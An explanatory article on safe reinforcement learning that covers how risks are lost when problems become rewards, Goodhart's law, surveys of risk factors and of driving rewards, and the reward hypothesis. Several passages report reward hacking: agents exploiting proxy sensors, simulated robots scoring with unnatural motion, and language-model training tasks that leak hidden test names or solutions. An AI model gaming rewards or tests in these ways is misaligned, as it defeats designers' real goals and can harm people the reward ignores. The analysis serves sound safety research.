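# Externally defined risks and the reward a reinforcement learning agent optimises

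## How a reinforcement learning problem is specified and where risk enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it learns to maximise its total reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robotics, data centre cooling and healthcare, and more recently to fine-tuning large language models. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield concerned with agents that could do damage while they learn or afterwards.

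People who worry about such damage describe in ordinary terms what caused it, who suffered and how badly. The agent has no access to those descriptions, only to a formal problem and a stream of numbers, so anything the designers did not turn into numbers does not affect training.

### The formal problem

The usual formal problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of safe reinforcement learning, write it as a tuple of four parts:

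M = ⟨S, A, T, R⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Each such step, written (s, a, s′), is called a transition, and R(s, a, s′) is its reward.

"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, points out that this assumption does not limit generality in principle, because one can always expand the state to include the relevant history. Adding variables to the state so that a reward or cost can depend on them is called state augmentation. Designers have to recognise that these variables are needed and add them to the state themselves.

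A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching it sooner gives a higher return. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, V(π) = E[G₀ | π]. It typically has no access to T and has to learn from the transitions it samples.

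The states S, actions A, transition function T and reward function R fully specify a reinforcement learning problem, so two problems that share them have the same best policies, whatever the states stand for. A board game with a pit in one square and a hospital ward with an open stairwell are the same problem if these four elements match.

### A robot that records only contact

Suppose a robot carries medicines through a hospital. Its state includes its position, its load, whether something blocks its way, and a "contact" flag that records whether the robot has touched something, but not what it touched. The designers set a reward of −10 for each contact and subtract 1 for every second of travel to discourage delay. If the robot bumps a carton on Monday and a child on Tuesday, at the same spot and speed, the two events are the same transition. Since the reward R is a function of transitions,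 it includes the same −10 for contact both times.

No single penalty for pushing past an obstacle suits both a carton and a child. Suppose the obstacle will clear in 12 seconds. Ignoring discounting, waiting reduces the total reward by 12 and pushing past reduces it by 10, so the best policy is to push past, whether the obstacle is a carton or a child. With a penalty of −1,000, the robot waits for the child, but it will also wait behind an abandoned carton for a quarter of an hour rather than nudge it.

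A human supervisor who sees what happened and gives −1,000 for a child and −1 for a carton would not fully solve this. An MDP allows random rewards, but R is then their average for the given transition. If one contact in a hundred involves a child, the average is 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × (−1) = −10.99, and this same value applies to both kinds of contact. The position in the robot's state would help somewhat, since the average would be worse near the children's ward and the robot would learn to take care there. But it would still treat a child who wanders into the storage corridor as it treats a carton.

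*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that the simplest safety term for self-driving cars is a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise, and it cites a dozen papers that use this term. A minor bump at low speed then receives the same penalty as hitting pedestrians at high speed. A few designs vary the penalty with what the car hits, and one increases it with the square of the car's speed. Others base the penalty on the damage done, which a simulator can report but which is extremely difficult to calculate on a real road.

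Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalise the point by defining a risk factor as a group of undesirable transitions that someone outside the problem picks out for their real-world meaning. Their central claim is that formulating a problem as reinforcement learning loses information about cause and effect and the link to the real world, so nobody can derive a risk factor's source, target or severity from its transitions. They call these properties external attributes and contrast them with internal attributes, such as frequency and timing, which can be derived from the transitions.

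The hospital robot is an example. One can calculate from T how often a given manoeuvre ends in contact, and see from R that the penalty is immediate. But neither specifies whether the robot touched a person, how much harm the contact did, or whether the robot's steering or the child's running was to blame.

But the example fits partly because of how its designers chose S. If they add a camera and a variable for "person", the two contacts become different transitions, and anyone who knows what the variable stands for can identify the target of each contact. Even then, the agent has no reason to treat the contacts differently until the designers assign them different rewards. "Lost" could therefore mean that this particular state leaves the information out or that no choice of state could hold it, and the claim is much stronger in the second sense.

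### Adding a cost and a budget

Designers who do not want safety traded against speed can keep a separate account for it. A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with a constraint attached. In the most common form, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the constraint consists of a cost function c(s, a), a discount factor for the cost, and a budget, here written b. The cost function is a second numerical signal that counts unsafe events apart from reward. The expected total cost of a policy has the same shape as its expected return:

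C(π) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …]

and the problem becomes:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

For the robot, suppose c is 1 whenever the contact flag is on and b is 0.2 per delivery round. Without discounting, the robot is then allowed an average of one contact in five rounds, however punctual its deliveries are.

Many algorithms solve this by turning the constraint back into a penalty. They maximise V(π) − λC(π) and adjust λ, the penalty per contact, until the policy stays within the limit on contacts. The designers set the limit instead of guessing the penalty, which is often easier because a hospital can discuss how many contacts to allow per round more sensibly than how many seconds a contact is worth.

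This constraint does not protect the child, because its cost function takes the same states and actions as the reward. The child and the carton each have a cost of 1, so the robot could use its whole budget on children. The other constraints that Wachi and colleagues catalogue, some much stricter, also take their costs or lists of unsafe states from S and A.

Designers sometimes discard available information about risk. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated test environments, builds on an older suite, OpenAI's Safety Gym, which by default reduces every cost to 0 or 1. A robot that grazes a vase therefore incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying, although the simulator has the vase's velocity. Ji and colleagues object that this hides how badly a robot broke the constraint, and that the signal becomes even less informative when several violations happen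 at once.

### Goodhart's law

Even if the designers have recorded the right things and weighted them sensibly, the reward can still go wrong because training optimises it. The true objective is what the designers or the affected people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function used in training is a proxy for that objective, so it is called the proxy reward. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when used for control.

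Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can only act on a metric M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for favourable noise. If a hospital tests fifty robots for a week and buys the one with the fewest contacts, part of that robot's record is luck. When the goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate that scores four points above average on the metric is expected to be two points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

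The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal does not hold. Wind speed rises with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground is unreliable higher up. Similarly, a robot that learns to avoid all contact may do so by staying parked.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises the metric without improving students' learning. A less obvious example is a wind farm, which slows the wind that the planners measured before they built it.

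The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Reinforcement learning resembles the bounty scheme because the designers set an incentive and the agent searches for whatever earns it, including methods the designers never considered.

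### Three ways for a reward to miss a risk

A reward can fail to account for a risk in three ways, and each needs a different fix. People often use "Goodhart's law" for any reward that leads to bad behaviour, so the term is too loose to be useful here.

The state may not record the risk at all. Nothing in the hospital robot's state varies with who was touched, so its reward cannot depend on that. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulates an agent that sets pandemic restrictions under a reward that covers health and the economy but omits political cost. Fixing the problem requires measuring the missing quantity and adding it to the reward.

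The reward may include a risk but give it the wrong weight. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give an example that Abouelazm and colleagues retell. A car faces a stationary obstacle, and the penalties for lack of progress add up until they exceed the penalty for crashing, so the collision penalty is too small. The hospital robot's reward has the same defect whenever a blockage lasts longer than ten seconds, and this is separate from its failure to account for children. A better weight or a budget would fix this defect.

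The reward may also track the risk only until an agent optimises it. Suppose the robot's contact flag depends on a pressure strip along its front bumper. In early trials the robot mostly drives forwards, so fewer recorded contacts mean fewer actual contacts. After long training, it learns to turn side-on through crowds, which bruises people but leaves the strip untouched and the flag off. Correcting the weight would not help, and the designers might not know that anything was missing, because the measure worked when they checked it.

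Only this last case is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a relationship that optimisation destroys. An unrecorded risk never had such a relationship, and a misweighted risk has one that is wrong from the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a compatible distinction for language models. It uses "reward misspecification" for any case where the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference, which can happen before any training. It reserves "reward hacking" for the process in which optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. According to the same survey, a high proxy reward does go with real quality early in training.

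Pan and colleagues instead sort proxies by the kind of mistake they contain: wrong weights, wrong concepts or too narrow a scope. Their class of wrong concepts includes both the omitted political cost and a traffic controller rewarded for high average speed rather than short average journeys. These two mistakes have different effects as the agent optimises harder. High average speed goes with short journeys until a capable enough agent discovers that it can stop a car on the slip road, which keeps the motorway flowing but leaves that car's passengers stuck.

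The three cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. In another of Pan and colleagues' tests, on the Atari game Riverraid, the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, which is clearly an error of weight. The weight was wrong throughout, yet true reward at first rose with the proxy. It stopped tracking the proxy and fell only with further training. A fall in true reward is therefore not enough to identify which mistake the designers made.

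### Predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

Better sensors can identify the target of a harm and perhaps its severity. Identifying its cause is harder and requires a structural causal model, which consists of an equation for how each variable is produced and a probability distribution over outside influences. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every standard reinforcement learning environment implicitly encodes such a model. For an MDP, the main equation is s′ = f(s, a, u), where u stands for everything the state leaves out, such as a wet floor or a running child. Averaging over u recovers the transition probabilities T.

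Such a model lets us separate three kinds of question, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means predicting from what one observes. Doing means predicting what will follow from an action, such as whether the car will avoid an accident if it brakes hard. Imagining means looking back at what did happen, for example to judge whether the hard braking prevented the accident.

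The results observed after an action differ from the results of choosing that action when something unrecorded affects both the action and the result. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of doctors who choose treatments partly by intuition. Similarly, if nurses steer the hospital robot and slow down whenever children are nearby, the logs may show more contacts at low speed, even though slowing down prevents contacts.

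Knowing the probability of each outcome of an action also does not settle what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Suppose a robot hits a child half the time, whether it passes on the left or on the right. The child may run at the robot on half of all days and reach it on either side, or may stand still on the left or the right with equal chance and be hit only if the robot chooses that side. T is the same in both cases. Yet after a collision on the left, passing on the right would have avoided the collision only in the second case. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that answers at a lower level almost never settle questions at a higher level. Counterfactual harm is how much worse off someone is than they would have been had the agent taken a stated default action. This is a question at the highest level, so T alone does not settle it.

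## Surveys of which risks researchers write into their problems

The hospital robot is an invented case, and its designers could have chosen a better state and a better reward. Two surveys offer evidence of what researchers choose in practice. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues catalogued the risks in 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, which helps show which risks researchers include in the formal problem. Knox and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, went through 19 papers on self-driving cars and calculated how their rewards trade crashes against progress. Their calculations are evidence of how much weight a risk gets when it is included.

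### How the 2023 survey found its papers

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues searched six digital libraries for English-language papers published between January 2017 and August 2022. The search returned 418 papers that contained "safe reinforcement learning" or "safe RL", or that combined "reinforcement learning" with a phrase such as "risk sensitive" or "risk management". The team kept the 72 in which risk affected the problem or its solution and which also proposed or extended a method for a specific application, included at least one experiment and came from an AI-related venue.

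These papers contain 168 experiments, and a typical paper has two. Robot control is the most common kind, with 62 experiments, followed by grid worlds, with 42. A grid world is a board of squares on which the agent moves, often with holes or cliffs to avoid.

A paper that penalises collisions but never mentions safe reinforcement learning or risk would not match the search. The sample therefore consists of researchers who already had safety in mind. If they leave out some kind of harm, other researchers probably do too, but the survey gives no way to measure how often. It also found few papers on medicine and economics, where its authors had expected more. Its coverage ends in August 2022, so it has little bearing on the language models that companies have since trained with reinforcement learning.

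### What counts as a risk factor

The survey's definitions start from an outcome, which is any group of possible transitions that means something to an outsider. "The robot touches something" is an outcome, and so is "the robot delivers the insulin". Each transition also has a utility, a number that is higher for more desirable transitions:

U(s₁, a, s₂) = R(s₁, a, s₂) + V(s₂)

Here V is the value of the state the agent reaches. In the survey, V can be zero, so that only the immediate reward counts, or the best return the agent can expect from that state, with or without a deduction for risk.

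An outcome is a domain risk if each of its transitions is bad luck, meaning that the same action in the same state could have led to something outside that outcome with a higher utility. For example, skidding on a wet floor is a domain risk because the same step on the same floor usually ends well.

Driving into a wall is different because it always ends badly. For such cases, the survey defines exploration risk, which covers transitions that the agent has not yet explored enough and whose utility falls below a threshold u. For example, a hole in the floor is an exploration risk until the agent has learned where it is.

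An outcome that an outsider picks counts as a risk factor only if it is also a domain risk or an exploration risk. The definition therefore combines a human judgement about meaning with a numerical test. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues exclude the harm an agent does simply by choosing a worse action than it could have, reasoning that every non-trivial problem has this.

### Seven attributes and 178 risk factors

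The team found 178 risk factors in the 72 papers and labelled each one on seven attributes. The external attributes are source, target and severity. Uncertainty separates dangers that an agent can avoid once it knows the environment from those that also involve chance. Interference records whether the agent can still reach its goal, and whether it loses reward on the way.

| Attribute | Kind | Number of risk factors with each label |
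|---|---|---|
| Source | External | Environment 151; another person or agent 16; the agent itself 11 |
| Target | External | The agent itself 148; objects or surroundings 20; another person or agent 10 |
| Severity | External | None 67; low 29; medium 45; high 15; fatal 22 |
| Uncertainty | Internal | Avoidable with knowledge 90; also involves chance 88 |
| Interference | Internal | No loss of reward 57; some loss 74; goal out of reach 47 |
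| Frequency | Internal | Certain 112; 50% or more 15; 25–50% 3; 10–25% 9; 1–10% 4; under 1% 0; unknown 35 |
| Timing | Internal | Immediate 127; delayed 51 |

Several of the labels applied to the 178 factors mean something narrower than they seem to. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that researchers mostly study agents that endanger themselves in hazardous surroundings, with immediate consequences and often no real-world stakes. Only 10 of the factors, about 6%, mainly threaten other people or agents.

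"Certain" does not mean that the harm happens all the time. The survey defines frequency as

p = (1/|Z|) Σ P(outcome | s, a), summed over the pairs (s, a) in Z

where Z contains only those combinations of state and action that can produce the harm. If driving into a wall always causes damage, then p = 1, even if no sensible robot ever does it. The 112 certain factors are mostly fixed hazards of this kind. The empty bottom category is more informative. Nobody in the sample studied a harm that follows a risky action less than once in a hundred times, although most fatal accidents on roads and in hospitals are of that kind.

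The 67 factors with no severity reflect the test environments more than the researchers' priorities. The survey gives this label to any problem that does not represent a real situation, such as a grid world where an agent can fall into a hole but nobody is hurt.

In the survey, the "source" of a risk is whatever explains why the danger exists, not who caused a particular accident. When an agent walks into a hole, the source is the environment, because it contains the hole. The survey treats rules that the designers impose the same way. Constraints and costs account for 36 of the 178 factors, and the environment is the most common source for both. An accident investigator would classify these cases differently, and would need a causal model to do so.

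### Who is at risk, according to the labels

The figures for target need the most careful interpretation. The ten factors that mainly threaten others come from seven papers. Five of those papers include experiments with portfolios, share trading or a business that can go bankrupt, so many of the people at risk are presumably investors. The seven include none of the self-driving papers that the survey cites.

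Seventeen papers contain at least one fatal risk factor. According to the survey, these risk factors arise mostly in self-driving cars and medicine. In 16 of the 17 papers, the target of every risk factor is the agent itself. One of the 16 is the survey's example of a fatal risk in medicine, so a patient's death appears in the data as a threat to the program that chooses the treatment.

The cause seems to be the labelling rule. Each factor has a single target, and a risk targets the agent if it hinders the agent's progress towards its goal. A fatal crash ends the episode, so it counts as a risk to the agent. The 148 factors therefore do not show that researchers forgot about patients and pedestrians. They may show that it is hard to keep track of who gets hurt when reading a formal problem, even for people who have just argued that formal problems lose this information.

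The authors assigned the labels themselves, using their own categories, and do not report how often two of them agreed. Some labels are debatable. In one experiment, an agent drops bottles as it carries them. The survey rates the severity as low because someone only has to pick up the glass, but adds that it might be higher if people often used the path.

The line between external and internal attributes is also less sharp than the survey suggests. Its examples of risk factors include a self-driving car that crashes intentionally and one that crashes because of imprecise controls. A transition includes the action, so we can distinguish a car that steers into the wall from one that steers clear but hits it anyway. Part of the source of the risk can therefore be derived from the transitions, but they do not show whether a worn motor or a gust of wind spoiled the manoeuvre.

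### When the reward ignores the harm

The numerical test in the definition has a bigger problem. Suppose the hospital robot loses 1 point per second and nothing for contact. It takes one second to squeeze past a bed, and either passes cleanly or bruises the patient's arm. Both transitions give a reward of −1 and leave the robot with the same prospects, so they have equal utility.

The bruise is then not a domain risk, because the luckier result has no higher utility. It is an exploration risk only if its utility is below the threshold u, in which case the clean pass is an exploration risk too. If u is low enough to exclude ordinary driving, the bruise is not a risk factor at all, even though the hospital objects to it.

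Raising the threshold would make the bruise qualify as a risk. The survey does something similar when it argues that every domain risk is also an exploration risk. It assumes that the agent knows nothing yet and sets the threshold just above the highest utility in the group. But by that method, the clean pass and delivering the insulin on time also qualify. The test no longer excludes anything, so the definition depends entirely on the outsider's choice.

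The survey does call utility "user-defined" and says that it allows for different preferences about risk. On this reading, the hospital could assign the bruise a utility of −500 whatever the reward is, as long as the state records the bruise. But this is hard to reconcile with the formula that follows, which defines utility as the sum of reward and state value. The survey also calls a risk factor immediate if it still counts as one when utility equals the reward alone, and delayed otherwise. A bruise that hurts at once but doesn't lower the reward is therefore classed as delayed. Likewise, the 127 immediate factors are those that lower the agent's reward at once, which may or may not be when a person is harmed.

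If utility comes from the reward, a search for risk factors can find only harms that the designers have already turned into numbers. Harms left out of every reward would be missing from the 178, and these matter most for the gap between described risks and trained behaviour.

The survey does not mention Goodhart's law. Its closest remark is about "reward farming", in which an agent fails at its task and exploits a design flaw to collect reward indefinitely. The law may still be relevant, because a reward that ignores who gets hurt can protect people only through proxies such as contacts or speed, and training may undermine these. The survey's counts are not evidence that this happens, because it examined how researchers describe their problems, not the harm that trained agents caused.

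### Eleven questions for designers

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recommend that designers draw up a profile of the risks before they train anything. They offer eleven questions to start with, while admitting that they do not yet have a sound method. The questions cover:

- the agent's goal, and what stands in its way during learning and afterwards
- situations to avoid at all costs, and whether avoiding them matters more than the goal
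- situations to avoid if possible
- other people or agents in the environment
- lasting changes that the agent could make to its surroundings
- errors in its sensors and in its movements
- changes in the starting or final conditions
- better ways of doing the task

A designer would then label each answer with the seven attributes and choose which risks to simulate, since not all of them will fit.

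For the hospital robot, the question about sensors could well have exposed the contact flag. The question about other people is weaker. It is about whether they help or hinder the task, and whether the agent should protect them or plan around them, but a child in the corridor neither helps nor hinders the task. None of the questions is directly about who could get hurt or how badly, so external attributes are considered only when the designer labels the answers.

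### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues directly examined the rewards in papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They collected 19 papers, including every one they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues and a few from more specialised ones. They studied ten of these in detail, usually after writing to the authors, because the papers rarely described the whole problem. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the others is a warning.

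| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Preference order | Does it rank drives as people would? | No in 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | How many crashes does it tolerate? | Too many in 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Do trained agents earn reward in unwanted ways? | No blatant cases |
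| Missing attributes | Does it omit an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did designers adjust it until training went well? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors explained their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. It speeds up learning, but the extra reward can conflict with good driving. One of the 19 papers penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The audit cites Goodhart's law in discussing this problem.

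The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Practically everyone would rather the car stayed parked. Crashing was impossible in one of the ten problems. Of the other nine, seven had rewards that gave the drive ending in a crash a higher return than staying parked.

In the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, for example, the reward is 1 point per metre of progress, and a fully damaged car loses 0.00002 points. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. In another problem in the audit, the state includes what the car hits, and the reward deducts 100 points for a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for a tree or a pole. But the reward also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h the car makes up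 the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in less than a fifth of a second.

One of the seven failing rewards comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Without it, six of eight fail. Safe arrival has the highest return under all nine rewards, so an agent that can reliably arrive unharmed has reason to do so. The wrong ranking matters when safe arrival is uncertain and the agent has to weigh a risk against not going.

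### Indifference points

The third check measures that trade-off. If crashing is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving, there must be some probability p of arriving safely at which driving and parking are equally good:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the return of each drive. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth −50 and staying parked is worth 0. If p is the probability of a safe trip, driving is worth the same as staying parked when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. The car then makes one safe trip for every two that end in a crash. It covers 10 km on the safe trip and 5 km on each of the others, so it crashes once per 10 km. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that should drive rather than stay parked.

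The same equation gives the penalty for any level of safety. If staying parked is worth 0 and a safe trip of L km is worth W, then tolerating one crash per D km requires

G(crash) = −W(D/L − ½)

For a rate of one crash per million kilometres, the reward for a crash has to be −100 × 99,999.5, or about −10 million. A designer who picks −100 because it looks large next to 100 is off by a factor of about 100,000, and one who picks −50 is off by about 200,000. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also gives 100 for arrival and −50 for a collision, though it adds other terms that would change the result.

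Only two rewards in the audit rank crashing below staying parked, so only these have an indifference point, at 1.02 km and 0.11 km per collision. To estimate the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers, Knox and colleagues took the rate for American drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. Even the stricter of the two indifference points allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate.

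The factor of 2,000 is rough because the human figures include only police-recorded collisions and the two rewards come from tests on routes of about 40 and 20 metres, which keeps the distance per crash low. Counting trips avoids the route-length problem, and the rewards then break even at about 25 and 5 safe trips per crash, both of which would be unacceptable for a taxi.

The stricter reward also has a penalty that rises with the square of the speed, and the audit assumes an impact at only 1.35 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, it would require about 45 km per collision. That is much better, and still far short of the estimate for drunk teenagers. (Anyone repeating the sum should note that the audit prints this reward's return for a crash as −515.71. Its formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

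Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that designers do not have to invent weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 and each crash kills one person, a car breaks even at one crash per 11.6 million km. The reward would then account for severity using a figure that officials already use, though the car would still have to detect whom it had hit.

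### Whether heavy penalties stop an agent from learning

A practical reason to keep penalties low is that an agent crashes often early in training. If it crashes on half its trips, then with the figures above its average return is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, so driving still earns more than staying parked and the agent keeps practising. With a penalty of −10 million, its average return is about −5 million, so it learns to stay parked and never gets better at driving.

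Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they object to solving it by changing the task. A given penalty discourages driving less as the agent improves, so a penalty that suits a beginner is far too lenient for a competent driver. They propose either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it as the agent improves until it matches the risk people will accept.

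This seems right in principle, since the acceptable number of crashes does not depend on how far training has progressed. But the audit did not test it, and lists a demonstration as future work. The objection also helps explain the results, because designers who adjust a reward until training goes well will tend to end up with a penalty low enough for an agent early in training. All eight groups that described their process had worked by trial and error.

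### Driving rewards since the audit

Later papers have not settled on a common scale. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. Under this reward alone, three successful trips offset hitting five pedestrians. Safe reinforcement learning often handles risk through a separate cost function as well, so the final behaviour may be safer than this reward alone would produce.

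*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 10 for any accident, whether the car collides, leaves the road or stops dangerously. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) deliberately varies the penalty to fill the simulated roads with drivers of different temperaments. Its cars receive a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty is at most equal to the reward for eight waypoints, and for some cars it is almost zero.

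Some designers try to put safety first. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a collision penalty that is meant to outweigh every other goal, and penalises unnecessary stops to keep the car from being too cautious. Whether the collision penalty outweighs the other goals depends on the same arithmetic as before.

Reviews of the field have mostly classified rewards, not tested them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups reward terms by purpose and shows how many papers use each, to help designers choose among them. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most papers simply add the terms together, which sets no priority between safety and progress. They found only one method for validating a reward, the audit's eight checks, and considered some of these impractical to do by hand in a domain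 as complex as driving.

### Rewards for robots, rewards from descriptions and rewards for code

Outside driving, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that come with popular robot simulators. In one suite, 9 of 67 trained policies for a humanoid earned more than 75% of the available reward for tasks such as walking and crawling. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. To check that the training method was not the cause, the team hand-wrote two simple programs, which scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

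In another suite, a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It did badly on a second reward in the same suite that reflects human preferences, so the simulator had enough information to detect the problem, but the main reward did not use it properly. People watching the robot on video may also miss the problem, because force is hard to see. The raters' judgements of whether a task had succeeded correlated with the official score at only 0.36 in this suite, against 0.78 for a suite of simpler manipulation tasks. The study is small, with only two raters, but it takes no fine judgement to see that some programs score well without walking.

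One way to handle risks that people describe in words is to have a language model translate the descriptions into a reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried this for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving, and checked whether the resulting reward ranked 500 simulated episodes in the same order as the true reward. Even an extremely detailed description often produced a reward no better than one written without any description of the objective.

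Comparisons were more successful. Language models first proposed a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. A person or a model then chose between pairs of imagined results, and the method calculated the weights from these choices. This addresses wrong weights, but the features still have to come from what the agent can observe.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start one step earlier, by having the designer ask why each goal matters until only fundamental objectives remain, and then find something measurable for each. Their own example shows how easily a risk can get lost at this stage. For the objective "minimize collisions", they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a sensor in the car would register hitting a lamp post far more strongly than hitting a child.

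Similar substitutions occur in programming. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists rewarding code for resembling a reference solution as a recurring failure, because code can resemble the solution and still not work correctly.

All these methods examine a reward on paper or after a short trial, but some flaws appear only during long training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a language model system, reports auditing the training environments before and during the run and making 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. In one public set of programming tasks, the feedback included the names of hidden tests. In another, the agent could find the correct solution in the project's version history.

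## Theorems on which risks a reward function can express

Knox and colleagues found reward functions for driving that rank a crash above staying parked, and larger penalties would have corrected that ranking. Several theorems published since 2021 partly answer the separate question of whether suitable reward values exist for every risk.

In these theorems, a reward expresses a preference if it ranks the agent's possible behaviour as people would, and it does not have to describe anything. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. A reward could therefore express how much worse it is to hit a child than a carton, even though nobody could tell from the numbers that a child was involved.

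### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of as maximization" of the expected sum of one number, the reward. If the hypothesis is true and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. The hypothesis also implies that every harm people want to avoid can be given a value on a single scale.

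Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what people's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start with histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and with a person who compares gambles over histories. The person prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, they always prefer the gamble that it produces. Such preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for which

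u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, and u is the value that the person's preferences give to a history. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. The reward r is Markov because it depends only on the latest step.

The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

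| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can rank any two gambles, with ties allowed | Refusing to weigh a patient's dignity against a faster delivery |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change their ranking | A limit on how often a harm may happen on average |
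| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | A harm so bad that no chance of it is acceptable |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A step scales every later difference in value by the same factor | A second injury that counts for more because of the first |

Completeness is controversial. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable. Anyone who writes a reward covering both assumes, perhaps without noticing, that they can be compared.

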